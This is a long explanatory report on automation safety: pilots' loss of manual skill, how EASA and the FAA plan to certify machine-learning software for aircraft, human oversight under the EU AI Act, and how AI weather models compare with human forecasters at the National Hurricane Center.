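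The FAA relies on advice for everyday hand-flying, and airlines can decide how far to follow it. In 2013 the agency urged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions are suitable, and in 2022 it published broader guidance on managing an aircraft's path. Most of the evidence favours the advice, because recent practice was the best predictor of skill in two of the larger studies. But the kind of practice matters. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, and the researchers concluded that this was probably not enough to maintain the skill of reading the instruments.

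Practising manual flying with passengers on board also carries some risk. Ebbatson recounts how the crew of an Airbus A321 chose to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They forgot to select a setting on the flight director, drifted above the correct path and then turned the guidance off. The pilot let the speed fall too far, and the tail struck the runway. British investigators considered his manual flying inadequate. An airline could respond by forbidding hand-flying or by requiring more of it, and the safest response is probably to have pilots do more of it in a simulator first.

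### Skill loss against the accidents automation prevents

Accident reports make automation look worse than it is, because investigators study the flights on which pilots mishandled an automation failure and not those on which automation kept a tired crew on course. Fatal airline accidents per flight have fallen more than tenfold since the early 1970s, as cockpits became more automated. Engines, navigation, weather forecasting and training also improved, so automation explains only part of the decline. Some of its benefits are easy to identify, though. Terrain warning systems alert crews who are about to fly into the ground, which was once one of the deadliest kinds of airline accident. The stall protection that Air France 447 lost would normally have prevented its co-pilot from stalling the aircraft.

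Automation can be worth having even if pilots lose some manual skill, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose crews without automation would cause 100 fatal accidents in 100 million flights. With automation, suppose one flight in 100,000 has a failure that the crew must handle by hand, and a well-practised crew gets it fatally wrong one time in 1,000. That is one fatal accident in 100 million flights. If lost skill triples the crew's failure rate, the total rises to three, still far below the 100 without automation.

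On those figures, nobody should remove the automation to preserve skill. But lost skill would still cause two of the three remaining accidents, and better training could prevent some of them. The calculation also assumes that the automation never causes an accident, which the 737 MAX crashes disproved.

Airlines can keep the automation and give pilots more practice. The skills that most need practice, navigation and fault-finding, are probably also the cheapest to maintain. Realistic hand-flying practice requires a full simulator, but Casner and colleagues point to evidence that computer-based simulators can help pilots maintain these other skills. They are less sure that pilots can be trained to closely monitor a system that almost never fails.

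## How aviation regulators approve software that learns

Regulators approve the conventional software behind most cockpit automation by checking how engineers wrote and tested its rules. A neural network, a common kind of machine learning, has no written rules to check. European and American regulators are still working out what evidence to accept instead. For now, they plan to keep machine learning out of functions whose failure could bring down an airliner.

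### From requirement to code to test

The main standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C, which both the FAA and EASA accept. Engineers work out how much harm a failure of the software could do. This sets the software's level, from A for failures that could destroy the aircraft to E for failures that do not affect safety. Levels closer to A require more checks.

Suppose software has to sound an alarm when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Programmers write the code, and testers try it just above and just below 500 feet, with the wheels up and down. Engineers record which lines of code meet each requirement and which tests check it. For critical software, they also measure how much of the code ran during the tests. Any line that never ran is a sign of a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

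Now suppose the software has to find a runway in camera images. Engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled photographs. The training adjusts the network's weights, which may number in the millions, until its answers match the labels. Nobody can tell which weights detect the edge of the runway, so engineers can't trace them to a requirement. Measuring how much of the network the tests use doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

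The requirement is also hard to write in full. Engineers can write "find the runway", but they can't describe what a runway looks like in every kind of light and weather, so the labelled photographs have to define it. If none of them shows snow, the requirement has a gap that nobody would find by reading it.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a neural network obeys a rule. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how researchers did this for a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, but calls the method impractical beyond a few thousand neurons because the computation grows so quickly with the network's size. A proof also needs a precise rule. Engineers can write one for collision avoidance because the inputs are distances, speeds and angles, but nobody has a formula for what counts as a runway in a photograph.

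### How much testing would be enough

Regulators want failures that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If a system fails at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion hours without a failure.

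Airlines worldwide operate nearly 40 million flights a year, or roughly 80 million flight hours at about two hours each. Every airliner in the world would therefore have to fly with the system for more than 37 years without a failure. If it failed once, the engineers would need about 4.7 billion hours instead. Strictly, they would also have to start again each time they changed the software.

Conventional software faces the same arithmetic, and nobody tests it for three billion hours. Regulators accept it because engineers can trace and inspect its rules, and because aircraft have back-up systems. Tracing and inspection are much weaker evidence for a neural network, so testing has to carry more of the case. How far it can do so depends on how serious a failure would be:

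| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

A hundred simulators running day and night could produce 300,000 hours in about four months. That makes Level C a sensible limit for now, and both EASA's early guidance and the planned industry standard stop there.

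The hours only count if the conditions resemble real flying. EASA therefore wants evidence that a developer's data cover the full range of operating conditions, and suggests dividing that range into cells and checking each one. Three conditions, such as visibility, distance and the angle of the sun, each split into ten ranges, produce 1,000 cells, and ten conditions produce ten billion. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this "a significant engineering hurdle".

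### EASA's first proposal

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI. The rules set general standards for two kinds of system, which EASA (2026) distinguishes by how much each does without a person.

At Level 1, the AI assists someone who makes every decision. One example is FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews organise information and compare options. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The FAA's SMART system also seems to fit Level 1, because managers decide whether to reroute a flight.

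At Level 2, which includes human-AI teaming, the AI can make some decisions and act on them while a person oversees it. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-training site, gives the example of a system that manages several air traffic control tasks under a controller's supervision.

The difference between the levels matters most when the person is not paying attention, because a Level 1 recommendation has no effect if a pilot ignores it, while a bad Level 2 decision takes effect if a controller fails to notice it.

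According to 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. Excluding systems that keep learning is easy to justify, because a network that kept changing would soon differ from the one the regulator had approved. Developers may still retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled process.

The proposal makes four main kinds of demand:

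- **Data.** Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent them. They must also keep training data separate from test data, because a network tested on photographs it has already seen could pass by memorising them.
- **Assurance.** Developers must show that the network performs well enough on new data and that small changes to an input do not upset it. Training usually takes place on powerful computers, so they must also check that the network behaves the same way on the smaller ones in an aircraft. After approval, organisations must keep monitoring its performance.
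- **Human factors.** The system must give its users explanations they can understand, and they need training and a workable way to override it.
- **Ethics.** Developers must consider matters such as privacy and unfair bias. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also lists the risk of deskilling here, and moves over-reliance to human factors.

EASA recognises that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is the right question, but it is much harder to answer than whether an override button works. Deskilling is even harder to assess before approval because it may take years to appear, so a regulator would have to keep testing the people as well as monitoring the software.

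EASA originally asked for comments on its first proposal by 10 February 2026, and the consultation closed in March. Ryan reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet published its responses. The second proposal, planned for 2026, had not appeared by then either. The first proposal will have limited practical force until the second connects the general standards to the existing rules for aircraft, flight operations and air traffic control. Until then, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects.

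### Automation without a person watching

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the person may be elsewhere or absent. Concept papers are non-binding guidance, but EASA uses them to prepare its rules.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper, explains that Level 3 has two forms. At Level 3A, the AI has full authority to act, but a person can step in when the system raises an alert. At Level 3B, nobody is involved. The concept paper proposes "delegated oversight" for such cases, in which an independent system does the watching that a person would otherwise do.

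A second system could be a good safeguard, perhaps better than a bored person. But calling it oversight obscures the fact that no person could then, in practice, reject what the machine does. Level 3A keeps a person but relies on the alert to bring them in, so Bainbridge's warning about operators called in by an alarm fully applies.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 2 or 3A AI systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050. AI has advanced so quickly that manufacturers may well ask for approval much sooner.

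### The FAA's approach and the joint standard

EASA has started with general standards, while the FAA has started with individual products. When a company proposes a system, it and the FAA agree on what evidence would show that the system meets existing rules, and they record this in a document called an issue paper. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Its first approvals will be for fixed systems.

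Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The company developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network complied with the rules. The network was not excused from any of the usual checks for being just one part of a larger system.

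This system was a good place to start because it was an easy case. The function is only Level D, since a poor recommendation would mostly waste fuel and the pilot can reject it. Engineers can also, in principle, compare the network's answers with the original algorithm's on as many simulated flights as they like, whereas a network that detects runways has no such algorithm to check it against.

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing a joint standard that both regulators could accept. It adds a stage for data and training to the usual process of writing and testing software. The committee reported that it was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). That month, EUROCAE still listed the standard as under development in its annual report (EUROCAE,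 2026).

The first edition will cover only fixed networks trained on labelled examples, up to Level C. If 120magl's summary is right that EASA's proposal excludes only systems whose failure would be catastrophic, the proposal could cover systems whose failure would be hazardous without any agreed standard for meeting it. The first edition also leaves out human factors, which the committee is studying separately, so manufacturers could follow the whole standard without showing that a pilot can catch the network's mistakes.

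The FAA is concerned instead that the standard puts too much weight on how developers build a network and too little on how the finished network performs. It wants measurements such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. This is reasonable, because regulators have decades of evidence that a careful process produces safe conventional software, but very little evidence that it produces safe neural networks. But the 3/n calculation shows that measurement also has limits, so the most critical functions will probably need strong evidence about both the development process and the network's performance.

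Researchers are also studying systems above Level C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) sets out a way to argue that a Level A system for lining an aircraft up with a runway is safe.

### How the EU AI Act reaches the cockpit

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Article 14, its general rule on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely, or over-rely, on a system's output.

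The rule has two weaknesses. People can know about a bias and still give in to it. Students in Skitka's study followed an aid they knew could be wrong. The Act's description of the bias also fits errors of commission better than errors of omission, where there is no output to rely on.

Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in an airliner. Article 108 of the AI Act instead amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's aviation safety law. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes detailed rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) described this approach while the Act was still a proposal, and NPA 2025-07 is the agency's first step in carrying it out. Manufacturers will therefore continue to deal with EASA. The phrase "take into account" leaves the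 Commission some room to adapt the requirements.

EASA's plans go further than Article 108 requires. Its terms of reference for this work also list the regulations on licensing pilots and controllers, which could let the agency address training and lost skills.

European law will thus require provision for human oversight of aviation AI, though much of the detail will be in specifications that EASA can revise itself. The law can also change. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to a package simplifying the AI Act, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The proposal behind the package, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would also have amended the Basic Regulation.

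The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 for aviation. Regulations give the captain final authority, but the FAA sets out its specific expectations for AI in a roadmap and in issue papers for individual projects, which are much easier to change than regulations.

### Objections about cost and delay

When EASA opened its consultation, companies were considering whether the cost of compliance would slow development or make them less competitive, according to Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety*. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for aerospace companies, worry most about having to satisfy two regulators separately. They argue that the added cost would probably keep companies from using machine learning at all.

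Machine learning engineers improve a network by retraining it repeatedly, but aviation standards call for completing and documenting each stage before starting the next. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this mismatch as a recurring challenge. If each new version needs months of checks, a company may keep flying an old network when it has a better one ready.

These costs matter for safety as well as profit, because a system can't warn a crew about an obstacle while it is waiting for approval. The concept paper addresses this with a "net safety benefit". If a developer shows that an AI system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This is sensible in principle, but the developer would have to estimate the benefit before the system had flown much, and would have a strong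 incentive to overestimate it.

EASA also replies that its demands rise with the risk, so simple systems should be approved more quickly. A software tool might need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two regulators agreed in June 2026 to bring their approval processes for new technologies closer together. A shared standard would probably save companies more than weaker rules in one region, because they sell the same aircraft in both regions.

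### Whether human review can carry the safety case

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks EASA's proposal may give machines too much authority. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against giving AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such operations.

The association's point about black boxes is stronger than its point about authority. Conventional automation already acts by itself, for example to prevent a stall, and few pilots would want to remove that protection. Unlike conventional software, a neural network acts for reasons that nobody can fully inspect. Giving it limited authority may be acceptable when conventional software can keep its actions within safe bounds.

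A deeper objection is that even when the pilot makes every decision, the required level of assurance may depend on how well people are assumed to catch the software's errors, as in Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX.

Suppose a network gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 hours, and a regulator wants such advice to take effect no more than once in 10 million hours. The pilot could miss only one bad recommendation in 100. If the limit were once in a billion hours, the pilot could miss only one in 10,000. Skitka's students missed 65 in 100, and a pilot who did the same would reduce the danger by only about a third. Airline pilots should do better than students, but to meet the stricter limit they would have to do 6,500 times better. That would take extraordinary vigilance, especially when the advice is almost always right.

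EASA replies that human oversight is only one of several safeguards. Conventional software can also monitor a neural network and block output outside set limits. Such a monitor would reject a cruising altitude that the aircraft cannot reach, but it might not detect that a camera system had picked the wrong one of two parallel runways. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a research review that found that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

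Regulators could also require manufacturers to measure how well pilots catch errors. The 3/n rule works here too. If a representative group of pilots caught all 300 bad recommendations in a simulator, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in 100 under those conditions. A test of that size is practical, but showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 bad recommendations. Even the smaller test would overstate how well pilots catch errors unless the bad recommendations were rare and came without warning, because people who expect mistakes look harder for them.

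## AI weather models in US national forecasting and hurricane prediction

The US National Weather Service, which needs no outside regulator's approval for its models, launched three AI systems of its own in December 2025. Its National Hurricane Center also uses a model from Google DeepMind. That model predicted storm tracks better than the Center's official forecasts at most lead times in 2025 and in the first part of the 2026 season. It had no such advantage in predicting storm intensity (wind strength).

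### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. Software estimates the starting values by combining observations from satellites, balloons and aircraft with the previous forecast. The model then uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until the end of the forecast period. At five minutes a step, a 16-day forecast takes 4,608 steps.

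Smaller boxes capture more detail, but halving their width requires roughly eight times as much computation, because each layer has four times as many boxes and the time steps must be about half as long. This is why physics-based models need supercomputers.

An AI model starts from the same estimate of the current weather but uses learned relationships instead of equations. It learns them mainly from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that scientists make by running a modern physics-based system over decades of old observations. In training, the network might receive the weather at noon on a day in 1995 and predict the weather at 6 p.m. The training software compares the prediction with the reanalysis and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Forty years of data contain about 58,000 six-hour intervals.

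The network predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next six hours, so a 16-day forecast takes 64 steps. Errors in each step carry into the next and build up, as they do in physics-based models.

AI weather models and the older models use different methods, so they tend to make different errors. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes this difference as valuable to forecasters who are judging how uncertain a forecast is. But the two kinds of model are not fully independent. Daryl Kleist, of the weather service's modelling centre, says in the CBS News report *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy* that the AI models owe much of their skill to training data that came largely from the older models. The AI models may therefore learn any consistent errors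 in the older ones.

### Why training on average error blurs a hurricane

Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 120 knots to one and 20 knots to the other. A network trained to minimise average squared error does best by predicting 70 knots for both. Its error is then always 50 knots, for an average squared error of 2,500. If it predicted 120 knots for one town and 20 for the other, it would be exactly right half the time and wrong by 100 knots in both towns the other half, for an average of 5,000. Training therefore favours forecasting a moderate storm in both towns, which cannot happen. Forecasts become more blurred at longer lead times because more outcomes are possible.

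Coarse grids add to the problem because a hurricane's strongest winds form a narrow ring around its eye, and a grid box 28 kilometres wide averages them with weaker winds nearby. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models persistently underestimate how strong storms will be. They developed a correction for the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

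An ensemble is a set of many forecasts from one model, each with slightly different starting conditions or random inputs. In the two-town example, half the forecasts would show a 120-knot hurricane at one town and half would show it at the other. None of the forecasts is blurred, and the share that places the hurricane at each town gives the probability for that town.

Developers can train a network to do this by scoring the whole ensemble. One common score is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Lower scores are better. If the outcome is either 120 or 20 knots, predicting 70 knots every time scores 50. An ensemble split evenly between 120 and 20 knots is also wrong by 50 knots on average, but its forecasts differ from each other by an average of 50 knots, so it scores 25.

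Larger ensembles of forecasts are more likely to include rare outcomes. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which describes the company's August paper in *Nature*, reports an increase from 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. If a scenario has a one-in-100 chance, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 forecasts will show it, whereas about ten of 1,000 should. These figures assume that the model's probability for the scenario is correct. If the model can't produce a very strong storm, none of its forecasts will show one, however many it runs.

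Averaging an ensemble can produce a storm track that none of its individual forecasts predicted. If half the forecasts show a storm hitting Louisiana and half show it hitting Florida, their average may show it hitting Alabama. The Hurricane Center's accuracy figures for DeepMind's model use the ensemble average, which usually has a smaller error than a single forecast but can hide a split like this.

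### NOAA's three systems

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, built its AI forecasting systems by extending Google's code. NOAA scientist Jacob Carley says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As massive winter storm hits, NWS has been using new AI-powered forecasts* (2026) that the improvement would normally take five to ten years with physics-based models. Forecasters were already using the systems for a winter storm in January 2026.

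ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) and insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) give NOAA's early results, and CBS News gives the computing cost of the first system:

| System | What it produces | Computing needed | Early results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGFS | One 16-day forecast, in about 40 minutes | 0.3% of the physics-based GFS | Comparable to the GFS |
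| AIGEFS | An ensemble of 31 forecasts | 9% of the physics-based GEFS | Skill lasts 18 to 24 hours longer than with the GEFS |
| HGEFS | 62 forecasts, combining AIGEFS and GEFS | Both ensembles | Consistently better than either ensemble alone |

The computing figures leave out the computing used for training. The hybrid's success suggests that the physics-based forecasts still contain information that the AI ones lack. But some of the gain may come from having twice as many forecasts. Comparing the hybrid with 62 AI forecasts would show how much.

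The systems were initially weak at predicting storm intensity. When they launched, CBS News reported that NOAA was still working on their hurricane forecasts and on the variety of outcomes in AIGEFS, an ensemble of 31 forecasts. Too little variety is a serious fault in an ensemble because it makes the outcome look more certain than it is.

*Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)*, published in June 2026, describes all three systems as operational and sets out plans to develop AI models for hurricanes (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The same month, the weather service opened public web pages that track the systems' accuracy (Levit, 2026, *Service Change Notice 26-60*). The pages compare forecasts with both observations and gridded estimates of the weather. Observations are the stricter test, because an AI model that has learned the errors in the gridded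 estimates could still score well against those estimates.

Du and colleagues also note that NOAA requires human oversight and final approval when staff use AI tools to write text or software. Their strategy has no similar rule for forecast models, so it does little to formally protect the forecaster's role.

### How the National Hurricane Center adopted AI

The Center forecasts each storm's position and strongest winds up to five days ahead, with updates every six hours. Model runs often finish too late for forecasters to use. At 3 p.m. Greenwich time, the Center publishes the forecast based on noon conditions, but the noon run of the GFS isn't ready until about 4 p.m. Forecasters instead use the 6 a.m. run, shifted to match where the storm was at noon. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Center's official check of its own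 accuracy, compares models in the versions that were available in time.

Forecasters also use consensus aids, which combine several models. One of the best, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects for its known biases.

Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science operations officer, describes 2025 as a season of experimentation. Staff and outside partners tested the AI models before anyone used them for operational decisions. Forecasters began using the models alongside their other tools in late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report. In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids.

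Google DeepMind trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The storm records give it direct examples of intensity, which may explain how it predicts intensity well with grid boxes 28 kilometres wide. DeepMind says it is still an open question why the model works so well at this resolution. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable" because they like to know why a forecast is right.

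### Track and intensity in 2025

The Center's verification gives these average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles:

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
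| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15–18% smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead, but this advantage had almost disappeared by four days, and the official forecast was slightly better at five. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind had no advantage at one day but was 27% better at four days and 22% better at five. The longer lead times matter because evacuation orders and preparations begin three to five days ahead (Fortune, 2025).

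DeepMind's short-range advantage in the Atlantic was as much as 18%, so Cangialosi and colleagues understate it by calling it slight. Hogsett's stronger claim, that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, was not true of track forecasts in 2025.

The results for intensity were much better for the forecasters. These are the average errors in knots:

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
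|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 days | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 4 days | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

The AI model and the official forecast were about equal in the Atlantic, but the official forecast was better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. Other AI models did far worse. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model beat the official forecast on track in 2025 but had essentially no skill on intensity. The European Centre's physics-based model also had little or no skill on intensity, so skill on track does not guarantee skill on intensity for either kind of model.

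DeepMind reports that, in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its advantage over the Center's forecasters is smaller, partly because they were already better than most of the models they used. In the Atlantic in 2025, the model's three-day track error was 66.5 miles, which matched the official forecast's error at about 63 hours, a gain of nine hours. In the eastern Pacific, the gain was about 15 hours.

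The evidence is also less independent than it looks. Cangialosi and Martinez, who helped write the Center's verification report, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper, as did James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who supplied the main figures for 2026. This overlap is a weak reason for doubt, because anyone can recalculate the forecast errors from the recorded forecasts and storm positions.

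### The 2026 season

In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports Franklin's results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. DeepMind's model again had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model. It beat the official forecast by up to 30% at five days, and its advantage was greatest at four and five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

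Those figures include no Atlantic hurricanes because the season's only one, Isaias, formed in October. Meszaros reports that conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The Center's blended forecast was better on the storm's intensity.

### When departing from the model helps

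A forecaster who departs from the most accurate model will make the forecast worse on average unless they have information the model lacks. That information may include the storm's current structure. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told AFP that an algorithm does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to determine it. If this knowledge helps, it should help most in the first few hours. Consistent with this, the official intensity errors at 12 hours were about 14% smaller than DeepMind's in both basins.

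Combining models also improves forecasts, and software can do this without human judgment. In the eastern Pacific, the official three-day intensity error was 10.5 knots, only slightly below the best consensus aid's 10.9, so software could have provided most of the advantage over DeepMind. In the Atlantic, forecasters beat every consensus aid by at least 8% at three days, but they could see DeepMind's forecasts for most of the season, which may explain some of their success.

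Departing from an AI model makes a forecast worse when it means giving weight to less accurate models. For Isaias, averaging DeepMind's early track with the conventional ones would have pulled the forecast west, away from where the hurricane hit. But forecasters have to choose before they know which model is right, and Hogsett says traditional models did better on some storms in 2025. A bad forecast is also harder to spot when nobody can follow how the model produced it.

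Forecasters also depart from models to keep the forecast steady. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii's westernmost islands in September 2026, DeepMind had the smallest track errors, but its forecasts jumped back and forth while the official track moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track faster. Local 10 reports that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because people use each forecast to make costly decisions, such as whether to evacuate.

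Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model's latest run moves a storm's landfall 100 miles east and the forecaster moves the official track only 50. If the storm comes ashore at either the old position or the new one, the official forecast will be 50 miles off. Following the model would give no error if the shift is real and a 100-mile error if it isn't. If 60% of such shifts are real, following the model gives an average error of 40 miles and scores better in the verification. But if the harm grows with the square of the error, moving halfway is better unless more than 75% of shifts are real. Average error, the measure in the Center's tables, therefore undervalues caution when large misses do disproportionate harm.

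The Center could learn more by publishing how often forecasters improved a forecast when they departed from the best model, and by how much. It already records the forecasts and the storms' actual positions. These figures would also help forecasters guard against automation bias by showing them the kinds of storm in which they had been right to disagree with the model. Without them, a forecaster who sees the model perform best season after season may stop disagreeing with it even when the evidence justifies doing so.

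### Why one season is weak evidence

The Center's comparison for the Atlantic in 2025 contains 59 five-day forecasts. Because forecasters make them six hours apart, they cover less than 15 days in total, and consecutive forecasts of the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way. The number of storms is therefore a better measure of the evidence than the number of forecasts. If a model and a forecaster were equally good, the model would still be more accurate on at least seven of ten storms about 17% of the time.

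One difficult storm can also change the average error. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in the official track forecasts in 2025 were much larger for Imelda and Fernand than for strong hurricanes such as Melissa. According to NOAA slides, DeepMind's model was comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast for Melissa's track.

Some seasons are also harder to forecast than others, so the Center measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline, which uses only past storm behaviour and the storm's recent movement or strength. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official three-day intensity error was 45% larger than its average for the previous five years, while the baseline's error was 65% larger than its own average. The forecasters' skill therefore rose from 43% to 50%, even though their forecasts were less accurate.

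The mix of storms changes too. In 2026 the Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026). A good overall score for 2026 will therefore mostly reflect the Pacific, where DeepMind's model also did best at long range in 2025.

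In 2025, DeepMind's five-day forecasts had an advantage of only 6% over the official forecast across the two basins combined, compared with 30% in the first part of 2026. The 2026 figure also covers the central Pacific, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the size of the advantage is clearly uncertain. The model may have improved, the storms may have suited it better, or the difference may be due to chance. Lowry told Meszaros that developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, so last season's results may come from a version that forecasters no longer use.

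Luck probably doesn't explain all of DeepMind's lead on tracks, because its model did well in two basins in 2025, again in 2026, and in the company's tests on earlier storms. Forecasters have good reason to give its track forecasts a lot of weight, but much less reason to give that weight to its intensity forecasts. The Center published its 2025 verification on 30 March 2026, so its full figures for the 2026 season will probably appear in spring 2027.

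## What human forecasters still decide

A meteorologist at a local weather office may have only minutes to decide whether to warn people of a flash flood, whereas hurricane forecasters have days to compare models. In the United States a person still makes the flash flood decision, though agency policy protects this arrangement more than law does. A timely warning achieves little if nobody acts on it. In July 2025, phones at Hunt, Texas, received an alert 106 minutes before the Guadalupe River reached flood stage there, but the floods killed at least 135 people across central Texas.

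### From model output to a phone alert

The National Weather Service has 122 local forecast offices, and each issues all the flood watches and warnings for its area. Forecasters usually start with model output, and if it shows heavy rain, they may issue a flood watch, which means that conditions favour flooding but do not guarantee it. Once storms form, forecasters rely more on radar and on gauges that measure rainfall and river levels. They issue a flash flood warning when flooding has begun, is imminent or is highly likely.

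The forecaster also chooses the warning's area, its end time and a tag for the expected damage. A basic flash flood warning does not set off mobile phones, but one tagged "considerable" or "catastrophic" does. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026), the Austin/San Antonio office tags all its flash flood warnings as at least considerable so that they reach phones. More people get each warning as a result, but the alert is less useful for telling a deadly flood from a routine one.

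The Federal Emergency Management Agency runs the system that sends out warnings but does not review or approve their content. The forecaster therefore has final authority over the warning. Local officials decide whether to order an evacuation, so forecasters also phone emergency managers and sheriffs to explain the threat and ask what they can see on the ground.

### The legal basis

A federal statute from 1890 makes the government responsible for forecasting the weather and issuing storm warnings. The Inspector General cites two later laws. The Stafford Act requires NOAA to support emergency managers at every level of government. The Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Act of 2017 requires each local office to have a warning coordination meteorologist, who prepares local officials for emergencies.

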